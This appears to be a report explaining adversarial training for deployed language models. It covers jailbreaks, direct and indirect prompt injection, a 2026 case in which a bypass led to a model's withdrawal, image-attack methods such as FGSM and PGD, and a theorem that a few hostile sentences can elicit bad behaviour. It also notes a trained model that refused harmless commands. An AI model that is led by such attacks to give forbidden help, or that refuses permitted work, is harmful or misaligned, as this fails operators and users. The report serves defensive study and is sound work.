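# Adversarial training as a defence for deployed AI models

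## Why operators expect attacks from their users

Adversarial training is a way to make an AI model harder to misuse. Developers collect inputs that make the model fail, pair each one with the behaviour the model should have shown, and train the model on the pairs. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, which learn to continue text by training on enormous amounts of it. Developers then train these models further to act as assistants.

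A language model is deployed once people outside the company that built it can use it, through a chat window, an app or a programming interface. The operator is the company or developer that offers the model to those users and is responsible for what it does. Sometimes the operator also built the model, as Anthropic did with the Claude models in its own apps. Operators often use another company's model instead. For example, a bank may rent a model to answer customers who click the help button on its website.

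Some of the operator's rules are trained into the model. Others are written instructions that the operator places before the conversation and that the user usually never sees. Both should take priority over whatever the user types. If the bank's instructions forbid investment advice, the model should politely refuse a customer who asks for a share tip, however the customer phrases the question. But no separate mechanism enforces this priority. The operator's instructions and the user's message reach the model as one stretch of text, with markers for who wrote which part, and the model must have learned to give the operator's part more weight.

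Misbehaviour here means any output or action that breaks those rules. The most obvious kind is giving forbidden help. Anthropic published a long list of cyber tasks it wants blocked for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. The list includes ransomware, other malware and the sabotage of power or water systems. A model can also break a rule that matters only to its operator. If the bank's assistant promises a refund that the bank does not offer, nobody is hurt, but the bank must honour the promise or disown it. A model that works as an agent, meaning that it runs code, browses the web or operates a computer on somebody's behalf, can also do harm through its actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, a document of test results, includes separate tests for the malicious use of its coding agent, of computer control and of agents that run influence campaigns.

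What counts as misbehaviour depends on the operator. Anthropic does not try to stop users from extracting the written instructions it gives Claude, because it publishes them. Another operator might treat the same leak as a serious failure.

The people who try to cause such failures have different aims. A user may use a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help that the rules forbid. A user may also try direct prompt injection, a message that overrides the operator's higher-ranking instructions, for instance by persuading the bank's assistant that they no longer apply. The two overlap, because overriding the operator is often a step towards getting forbidden help. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an email, a web page or other content that the model reads while working for an innocent user. An operator worried about its own users is concerned with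 jailbreaks and direct prompt injection. Indirect prompt injection is relevant to this report where developers use the same training against it.

### Average failure and worst-case failure

Most users do not attack the model. Anthropic reported in its launch post for Fable 5 that more than 95% of sessions never set off the new safeguards. However, a model can behave well on nearly everything people send it and still be far from safe.

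Suppose a model misbehaves on one in a million prompts drawn at random from ordinary use. An operator who tests it on 10,000 such prompts has a 99% chance of seeing no failures. Once the model handles ten million messages a day, it will fail about ten times daily, but the users who see those failures were not looking for them and mostly have no use for them.

Attackers deliberately search for prompts that get past a model's safeguards. If one prompt in a million succeeds, an attacker who drew prompts at random would have a 63% chance of at least one success after a million tries (1 − 0.999999^1,000,000), and software can make that many. Real attackers do better because they learn from the replies. They reword a prompt that nearly worked, or return to an earlier point in a conversation that went badly and try something else. Anthropic built an automated attacker that uses these methods for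 its own tests. It had 400 turns to get a short hacking task done, and it could restart or rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it.

Once an attacker has found a prompt that makes the model fail, they can reuse it or post it on a forum. If ten thousand people who want the same help then use the posted prompt, it will work on the first try for close to 100% of them. The model has not changed, so if the operator repeats the original test, the measured failure rate will still be one in a million.

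This is the difference between average-case and worst-case failure. Let f(x) be the probability that the model misbehaves on prompt x. The average-case failure rate is the mean of f(x) over prompts drawn from ordinary use. The worst-case failure rate is the largest f(x) over all prompts an attacker could send. In the example, f(x) is 1 for one prompt in a million and 0 for the rest, so the average-case rate is 0.000001 and the worst-case rate is 1. Training can reduce the average-case rate by another factor of a thousand without changing the worst-case rate.

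The success rate for attackers can approach 100%, but it can also be lower. A model's replies are partly random, so a prompt that worked once may fail the next time and need a few retries. Operators also notice popular attacks and block them. And a prompt that extracts one particular answer doesn't help someone who wants a different one. A universal jailbreak is more useful to share, because it is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes an early example, the "Do Anything Now" prompt for ChatGPT, which people could attach to almost any forbidden request.

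Reuse of this sort still happens. In May 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, and found that a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor worked on it unchanged. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every area tested, according to *Security Stress Test* (2026).

Other models hold up much better. FAR.AI later estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. It reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that its attacks did not break Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but that less than $300 was enough to jailbreak either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5. However, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

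Small success rates also add up over repeated tries. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical-weapons help. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 tries on Astra and 12 on Neon. These figures are rough because attempts are probably not independent. The same defence may stop the same trick every time, and an operator can ban the account.

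CNAS argues that an operator cannot get rid of every bad prompt. A model learns from examples which prompts to answer and which to refuse, and because what it learns only approximates the intended line, it will always misclassify some prompts. Anthropic likewise thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. It says it aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can catch an attack before anyone uses it at scale. An operator who accepts this will care less about whether a bad prompt exists than about how hard it is to find and how much it unlocks.

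Anthropic expected determined attackers to target Fable 5 because the model's hacking skills are worth money to criminals. AI Frontiers reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. However, the bypass that caused Anthropic the most trouble came from one of its investors.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released one new model in two configurations on 9 June 2026. It gave Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, to a small group of partners who defend important software. It released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller models that check requests and answers. These classifiers passed anything to do with hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

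Test results before release looked good. In a programme that paid for successful attacks, outside hackers spent over 1,000 hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. One partner sent Fable 5 harmful cyber requests in single messages, both plain and using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short trial.

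Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker might exploit. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Amazon took its report to the White House on the evening of Thursday, 11 June. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

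Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Shortly after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company needed government approval to offer either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, or it would face civil and criminal penalties, Fortune (2026) reported. The government relied on its power to control exports of technology that a foreign military or intelligence agency might obtain, according to a news report on the website of the Office of Representative Liccardo.

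The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m., three days after its release. Nolan (2026) noted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

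The government worried that hostile actors could do what Amazon had done. Officials said the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, and one told Axios that other models on the market did not raise the same worry because none reached the level of Mythos. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A group with links to China had reportedly already used the jailbreak. Nolan traces this claim to a Semafor report that relied on unnamed sources and could not establish what evidence the government had.

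Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

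Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of the month, gave more detail. Three less capable models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, had identified the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability, a detail the 12 June statement had left out. Every model that Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

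Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs the security firm Luta Security, sided with Anthropic. She read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question that defenders ask every day. In a blog post that Fortune (2026) covered, she said the whole technique was an ordinary request, a few words long, to fix some code.

This is the best public evidence on the dispute, and it favours Anthropic, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a great deal at stake. Moussouris saw the report because Anthropic asked her to review it. Under Anthropic's published categories, Fable 5 should refuse to write exploits. The comparison also covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It shows that weaker models could supply everything Amazon got from Fable 5, but not whether the same request, applied to harder code, would have drawn out skills that only a Mythos-class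 model has. That possibility is probably what worried the officials. The government has published no comparison of its own, and on 26 June CNAS still described the severity as contested.

By then the government had begun to loosen the restrictions. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives the number as more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. The classifier also caused more false alarms on ordinary programming work. Fable 5 came back for users worldwide on 1 July.

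### Grading a jailbreak

During those two weeks, the two sides had no agreed way to rate how severe the bypass was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on capability gain and breadth, which describe what the attacker gets, and on ease of weaponization and discoverability, which describe how soon the jailbreak could become a real-world problem.

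| Criterion | Scores low when | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | the output greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | the technique works on a single vulnerability | it works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | an attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | it works on the first or second try |
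| Discoverability | finding it takes months of specialist work | it is public, or so obvious that it might as well be |

The sum of the scores determines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level if the sum seems to understate the danger, but may not lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) highlights, among other examples, a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, which rates CJS-4.

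The most important rule is that a jailbreak with no capability gain scores CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone knew of it would have given attackers a huge advantage, but one that finds it today adds nothing because scanners already detect it.

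Anthropic's evidence indicates that weaker models matched everything in Amazon's report. On that evidence, the Fable 5 bypass provided no gain, so its rating under this rule is CJS-0.

If the officials were instead right that there was some capability gain, breadth would be above zero, since the technique found several vulnerabilities. It would still be low, because Amazon is known to have obtained only a list of flaws and one demonstration. Ease of weaponization would be high if Moussouris is right that a single plain request was enough, though Nolan's article describes a series of prompts, which would lower the score somewhat. Discoverability would get the highest score, because a programmer could type that request without intending an attack. The bypass would therefore score high on both measures of how quickly a jailbreak can spread, but its rating would still depend entirely on capability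 gain, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about. From the scale, they would have known that Friday to test for capability gain, but not whether there was any.

Anthropic drafted the scale after the shutdown, and its rule about zero gain leads to the verdict Anthropic had been arguing for, but the Log4Shell example suggests that the rule is sensible. CNAS proposes slightly different axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Anthropic's draft has no separate criterion for depth, which is whether a jailbreak survives a long conversation or a long agent task. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the large AI developers, proposed a rating system that measures much the same things as Anthropic's. The Forum modelled its system on CVSS, the standard scale for software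 flaws.

Any such scale matters only after somebody has found the jailbreak. In adversarial training, the operator searches for prompts that make the model fail before attackers find them, and trains the model to behave well on those prompts. The operator hopes the model will learn to resist whole families of attack, including prompts that nobody has written yet.

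## How attacks become training data

Adversarial training began with image classifiers, models that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that a change too small for people to see could make a neural network misclassify a picture. They called these altered pictures adversarial examples. The same adversarial example often fooled other networks, including ones with a different design or different training data.

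Szegedy and colleagues also tried adding adversarial examples to the training data. They compared this to hard-negative mining, an older computer vision practice of finding examples that a model gets wrong and training on more of them. However, finding each adversarial example required a slow numerical search, so training on large numbers of them was impractical.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived a much faster method from their explanation of why adversarial examples exist. A network receives a picture as a long list of numbers. Many of its internal steps are roughly linear, meaning they multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. Suppose a picture has 1,000 numbers and the weights have an average size of 0.1. If an attacker shifts every number by 0.03 in whichever direction does the most damage, the total changes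 by 3 (0.03 × 0.1 × 1,000), although no single number changes much. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out.

This explanation is probably incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it by examining how networks behave along the path from an ordinary picture to its attacked version. The networks were less linear along that path than in random directions, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The fast attack still works, though, and the effect of training on attacks is still easiest to see in a purely linear model.

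### An example with three weights

As a simple example, a model might read three numbers, multiply each by a weight and add the results to get a score. It answers "yes" if the score is above zero. For the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), the correct answer is "yes". With the weights (2, −1, 1), the score is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9, so the model gets it right.

An attacker who can shift each number by up to 0.3 lowers the two numbers with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight, which gives (0.2, 0.5, −0.2). Each shift lowers the score by 0.3 times the size of that number's weight. The sizes of the weights add up to 4, so the score falls by 1.2, to −0.3, and the model wrongly answers "no".

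With the weights (2, 0, 0), the original score is 1.0. The sizes of the weights add up to only 2, so the attacker can lower the score by at most 0.6, to 0.4, and the model still gives the right answer.

Training chooses between such weights using a loss, a number that is high when the model is wrong and low when it is confidently right. When the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", a common loss is ln(1 + e^(−score)).

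| Weights | Original score | Original loss | Worst score | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, 1) | 0.9 | 0.34 | −0.3 | 0.85 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.4 | 0.51 |

The two losses are almost the same on the original input, so ordinary training barely favours either set of weights. A slight advantage on some other input could make it favour (2, −1, 1). The gap between the worst-case losses is more than ten times as large, so training on worst cases strongly favours (2, 0, 0).

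For any linear model, the worst score is likewise the original score minus the product of the permitted shift and the sum of the weights' absolute values. Training on worst cases therefore discourages the model from relying on many inputs that each help only a little. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that this differs from penalising large weights, a standard technique, because the effect fades once the model is confident enough to withstand the attack.

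### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the general goal as one formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, such as a picture, and y is its correct label. The model's weights are together written as θ (theta), and L is the loss. The attacker adds a change δ (delta) to the input. The perturbation set S contains every change the developer assumes the attacker can make. In the example, S allowed each number to shift by up to 0.3.

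The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For each input, "max" means taking the largest loss that any permitted change can cause. E, the expected value, is the average of these losses over inputs drawn from the data. Finally, "min" means choosing the weights that make this average as small as possible.

The result averages the worst case in the neighbourhood of each ordinary input. If the value is close to zero, hardly any ordinary input has a damaging variant nearby. The formula does not cover attackers who can send inputs far from all ordinary ones.

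Training alternates between an inner search for damaging changes and an outer update of the weights. Both use gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list with one entry for each input number, showing how quickly the loss would rise if that number rose slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast method, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, uses only the sign of each entry:

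attacked input = x + ε × sign(gradient of L with respect to x)

The attack changes every number in the input by the full permitted amount, ε (epsilon), in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the worst case for a linear model, but it may not be for a neural network, because the network's gradient can change as the input changes.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps instead. It starts from a random point in the perturbation set, moves a short way in the direction given by the gradient's signs, recomputes the gradient and moves again. If a step leaves the perturbation set, PGD moves the input back to the nearest permitted point. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They let each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change people usually can't see.

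The outer update is an ordinary training step, except that the model trains on the attacked pictures, with their original labels. The developer then attacks the updated model again, because the old changes may no longer be the most damaging. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies the outer update if the loss is smooth enough and the search has found the true worst input. Adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on that input then also reduces the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the smoothness condition, and PGD only approximates the worst input. In the experiments, however, the loss on attacked inputs fell steadily during training.

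The inner search might not have worked, because the loss has many separate peaks and PGD climbs whichever one is near its starting point. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several pictures, and the runs ended on different peaks of almost equal height. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would probably not do much better than PGD, though they could not rule out an isolated higher peak.

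### Results on images

Mądry and colleagues' best-known early success was on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of the test digits correctly without an attack and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. An ordinarily trained network of the same design scored 99.2% without an attack, but one step of FGSM cut this to 6.4%. On CIFAR-10, a harder dataset, their adversarially trained network scored 87.3% without an attack and 45.8% under the strongest one they tried.

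CIFAR-10 later became the standard test. The public leaderboard RobustBench evaluates every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, under the same limit of 8 out of 255.

| Model on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Current record, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

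Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) hold the record with the model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed their model first in June 2026. Another entry adds a filtering step to the same model and scores 75.28% on AutoAttack, so Bunzel (2026) ranks it first in *VanillaBench*. RobustBench ranks it second because a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10%.

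Progress has been slow for such a small problem. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million artificial pictures. They measured how robustness grows with model size and with data quantity and quality, and estimated that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Even then, they expected accuracy under attack to level off near 90%. The estimate assumes the training methods of the time. They thought better algorithms and network designs would help, but nobody has passed them on the leaderboard in two years.

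### What changes with language

Text is made of separate tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A colour value in an image can change from 100 to 101, but there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog", so an attacker cannot simply follow a gradient in small steps. Trying every possibility is also infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10^90 ways to add 20 tokens to the end of a prompt.

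A developer can avoid this problem by attacking inside the model. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that an attack can change in small steps, as it can with colour values. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, defined a perturbation set in which each token's embedding may move a short distance. Finding one attack this way took 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for an earlier method that searched over real tokens. By their count, the whole training run needed 299 times less computation.

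Xhonneux and colleagues also had to change the objective, because an attack on an image classifier only needs to make the correct label less likely. For a harmful request, they looked for the change that made a particular harmful reply most likely. They then trained the model, under that attack, to make a refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. One version of their method also trained on ordinary conversations to stop the model from refusing everything.

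Researchers have not agreed on what the perturbation set for text should be. For images, limiting the size of the change is reasonable because a small change almost always leaves the correct label the same. In a sentence, however, adding "not" can reverse the meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues note in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that researchers on language models almost always allow any input. This is realistic, because a user can type anything, but it makes every possible prompt part of the inner search, and a developer can no longer measure how well the search has covered them.

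The label also becomes harder to define than in image classification, where a picture of a horse has one correct class out of ten. A request has many acceptable replies, and whether a reply breaks the rules can depend on the operator and on who is asking. Rando and colleagues argue that harm has no formal loss function, so developers usually have another model judge the replies. These judges make mistakes too. Many count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is useless.

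Rando and colleagues think this makes the problem harder than it was for images, where a decade of work has not produced a full solution. They also mention the opposite view, that the problem might be simpler for language models because a model only has to avoid certain behaviour in every context, while an image classifier must be able to give every answer in the right context. This seems right for the few things a model should never help with, but it is less convincing for most hacking questions, where the same answer can help a defender or an attacker.

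### The argument for using it on deployed models

For a deployed language model, the perturbation set no longer provides even a theoretical guarantee. A developer who trains on attacks must instead rely on four premises:

1. The developer can find failures before attackers do.
2. The developer can specify what the model should have done.
3. Training on one failure also repairs similar inputs.
4. The attacks that the developer finds resemble those that will come.

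These premises don't have to hold perfectly. If a developer finds half of the common attacks and training protects the model against most of their variants, attackers have to work harder. But if one premise fails completely, the training achieves little, even if the others hold.

### Finding failures before attackers do

For small changes to pictures, developers have good reason to trust their search for attacks, because PGD finds similar peaks in the model's loss from almost any starting point. But a failed attack does not prove that no attack exists. One defence on RobustBench scored 71.28% against AutoAttack, then fell to 64.20% when testers added attacks transferred from a related model. Such scores are upper limits on a model's robustness, and a better attack can lower them.

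The search is much less reliable with language. Rando and colleagues reported that people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst prompts. People used invented personas, long conversations and persuasion, while programs that searched token by token mostly produced gibberish. Automated attackers have improved since, and some, like the one Anthropic built, now work much as a person would.

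Even a long search for attacks can miss some. The outside hackers who tested Claude Fable 5 before its release were looking for a universal jailbreak, and Amazon then found a narrower bypass. An operator who wants to prevent narrow failures must also search for narrow bypasses, and there are far more of those.

A developer has some advantages over attackers. It can start months before release, run millions of attempts without anyone banning its account, and examine the model's internals. It probably finds many failures first, but it cannot expect to find all of them, so the defence depends a good deal on whether training on the known failures also protects against the ones it missed.

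### Specifying the right response

Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as a way of choosing new pictures to label, in which each picture gets the label of the nearby original instead of one from a human labeller. This rule lets a developer label millions of attacks automatically, but it fails if the permitted change is too large. Mądry and colleagues give the extreme case of an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half of its range, and who can therefore turn any picture into a plain grey square that has no correct label.

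The rule that an altered picture keeps its original label also fails at the usual limit of 8 out of 255. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people pictures that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best model. They estimated that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their original label, so people would score only about 90% on the test. For example, people no longer agreed that one picture showed a horse. Training on such pictures penalizes the model for giving the answer people would give.

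For clearly forbidden requests to a language model, the right response is easy to state. Xhonneux and colleagues used the same one-sentence refusal for every harmful request in their training data. Borderline requests are harder. Suppose Anthropic had found Amazon's bypass, the plain request to fix some code, before release. A refusal would have been the wrong label for most programmers, and full compliance might have been wrong for a few. The best label may be a partial answer, such as one that fixes the flaw but leaves out code showing how to exploit it, but somebody has to decide that for each type of request.

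The premise is therefore reasonable for the most dangerous requests and weak for ordinary requests that can also be used in an attack. Adversarial training does not remove this difficulty, because a model trained on badly chosen responses will learn to give them more reliably.

### Repairing similar inputs

Goodfellow and colleagues provided the first strong evidence that training a network on attacks helps it resist new ones. They trained a network on a mixture of ordinary MNIST digits and FGSM attacks, which they kept regenerating against the latest version of the network. Its error rate on attacked digits that it had not seen in training fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained instead on digits with random noise of the same size still failed on 86% to 90% of the attacked digits. Developers apparently have to train on the damaging changes themselves, since a random change of the same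 size is rarely damaging.

What a network learns also depends on how strong the training attacks are. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks only on FGSM attacks with a large permitted change, the networks learned to recognise that narrow kind of attack, but did badly on ordinary pictures and had no resistance to PGD. Networks trained on PGD also resisted other attacks. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy was 46.8% under an attack with a different loss function, close to the 45.8% under PGD. Training on one-step attacks such as FGSM has since improved. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a version that beats some multi-step methods with about a tenth of the computation.

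How well adversarial training works also depends on the size of the network. When Mądry and colleagues trained a small network on PGD attacks, it put every picture in the same class. Larger networks could fit the attacked pictures and still tell the classes apart.

In language models, the evidence for repair is encouraging but less complete. Xhonneux and colleagues trained models with 2 to 7 billion weights on attacks inside the embeddings, then tested them with attacks written in real tokens. On a model called Zephyr, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request succeeded on 10% of test requests, compared with 40% after the earlier training on token attacks. One version of Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, resisted every attack they tried. Repeating the training without attacks brought no improvement, so the gains came from the attacks. However, they tested only 40 harmful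 requests, and the rewriting attack still often succeeded against Phi-3 and Mistral models trained with their other method.

They also found a case in which training taught a model to refuse the wrong requests. The version of Zephyr trained on token attacks refused to tell a story when a user ordered it to, but answered a polite request for help building a bomb. The harmful requests in its training data were nearly all phrased as commands, so the model had learned, at least in part, to refuse commands rather than harmful requests. Training carries over to other inputs, but these may not be the ones the developer considers similar. More varied training data, including harmless requests that look like harmful ones, makes this mistake less likely.

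### A theorem about what training leaves behind

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a limit on what this repair can achieve. By their summary, if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can bring it out, and longer prompts do so more reliably, though the theorem itself needs stronger assumptions than the summary states.

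Picture the model's text as a mixture from two sources, one well behaved and one badly behaved. The badly behaved source has a weight α (alpha), its share of the mixture before anyone types a prompt. Each sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem assumes three things:

- α is greater than zero.
- After every possible prompt, the badly behaved source has an average score no higher than some negative number γ (gamma).
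- The two sources remain distinguishable. If the badly behaved source writes a passage, each new sentence is, on average, more likely to come from that source than from the other, by a factor of at least e^β on a logarithmic scale.

Under these assumptions, an attacker can write a prompt in the style of the badly behaved source. Each sentence is evidence about which source is writing, and the model continues accordingly. For any tolerance τ (tau), some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + τ, and its length in sentences is

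(ln(1/α) + ln(1/τ) + ln 4) / β

Suppose α is two in a billion and β is 10, which is within the range Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. After two sentences from the badly behaved source, the two sources are about equally likely to be writing. After three, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the bad one. If training makes α a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs less than one extra sentence to reach the same odds.

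Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B chat, a model that Meta had already trained to behave well. They could not separate the model into two sources, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and used its text as the attack. About three sentences were enough to make the original model's replies disagreeable, close to what the theory predicted. Putting instructions to behave well before the attack delayed the change by about one sentence. They found similar results for statements opposing immigration.

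These are mild behaviours, and the theorem is less general than its summary suggests. A small chance of producing one forbidden sentence does not imply that the model contains a source that misbehaves after every prompt. The assumption that the sources are distinguishable could also fail, because a model might learn that hostile text from a user is poor evidence about how it should reply. The theorem's β would then be small, and the prompt it guarantees could be too long to fit in the model's input. Adversarial training pairs hostile prompts with good replies, so it might teach a model to treat hostile text this way, but the theorem doesn't show whether it does.

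Wolf and colleagues found some evidence in the other direction. β was about five times larger in Llama 2 13B chat than in the version from before its safety training. They conjecture that this training may have made bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

The theorem is another reason for developers not to judge safety by how rare a behaviour is in ordinary use. It applies to a model with fixed weights, even if the operator generates several replies and picks the best-behaved one, but not to a separate safety classifier that can block the reply.

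### Resembling future attacks

Operators will rarely face exactly the attacks they trained their models on. In Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the network resisted changes to an image up to the size used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that size. An attacker who makes larger changes can therefore defeat the defence without any new technique. Attacks in language have no comparable size limit, and attackers who read about a defence can design their next attempt around it.

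However, many real attackers reuse old prompts. If DeepSeek had trained V4-Pro on the public jailbreak that already worked on its predecessor, people copying it from a forum would probably have had less success. Training on known attacks therefore plausibly protects against these attackers, but its protection against the few who invent new prompts is doubtful. Measuring how far the protection extends requires attacks that the developer kept out of training and attackers who know the defence and adjust to it.

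### Why developers start with the model itself

Despite these weaknesses, there are good reasons to make adversarial training the first line of defence. It changes the model's own behaviour, so the protection is present wherever the model runs. A bank that rents the model gets this protection without installing anything, whereas a safety classifier protects only the products where someone has switched it on.

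Adversarial training also adds no check at run time, so users do not have to wait while a second model reads each message. The extra computation happens once, during training, but it can be large. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a ten-step attack makes each training step on images take about nine times as much computation. Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, which users notice.

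The developer can also use access that most attackers do not have. White-box access means seeing the model's internal numbers, including its gradients, while black-box access means only sending inputs and reading the outputs. Mądry and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 network was right 45.8% of the time when the attacker could use its gradients, and 64.2% of the time when the attacker had to prepare the attack on a separately trained copy. A developer can therefore train against stronger attacks than an outsider can easily make. The developer can also train against attacks on embeddings, which a user who can only type text cannot make.

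This advantage is largest for a model whose weights stay private. If a company publishes the weights, as DeepSeek does, an attacker can compute the same gradients, and can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Even with private weights, a developer who attacks only through gradients and embeddings may miss the tricks that people find by talking to the model, so the developer needs a supply of those attacks too.

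## Collecting attacks to train on

Before collecting attacks, a developer should write down a threat model that states what the attacker controls, what they can see, what they may try and what counts as success. For images, the set of allowed perturbations covers most of this, but for language the developer has to state it all explicitly.

For the bank's assistant, the attacker might be a customer who controls only their own messages, not the bank's instructions or the model's weights. They can see the replies but not the instructions, start as many conversations as they like, and use software to write prompts. They succeed if the assistant recommends a share, or promises a refund that the bank does not offer.

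Indirect prompt injection needs a more detailed threat model, because the attacker controls only part of what an agent reads. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) let the attacker change one search result or other tool response, or a few unimportant files, but not files that hold trusted instructions. The attacker could see the user's latest message and test attacks on the defender model a limited number of times. Its goals included stealing simulated private data and deleting a directory. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also assumed that the attacker knows how the defence works, which is prudent because such details tend to leak.

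A threat model that is too narrow leaves some attacks out of training. *AutoPI* (2026) mentions a model that its developer had trained to recognise instructions hidden in tool results. Early versions became more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that a user pasted. A threat model that overestimates what attackers can do wastes training on attacks nobody can carry out.

### Four sources of attacks

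Red-teaming means using people or models to attack one's own system and find its failures before others do. Developers can also search for attacks automatically or look for them in live traffic.

| Source | Cost | Variety | Realism | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
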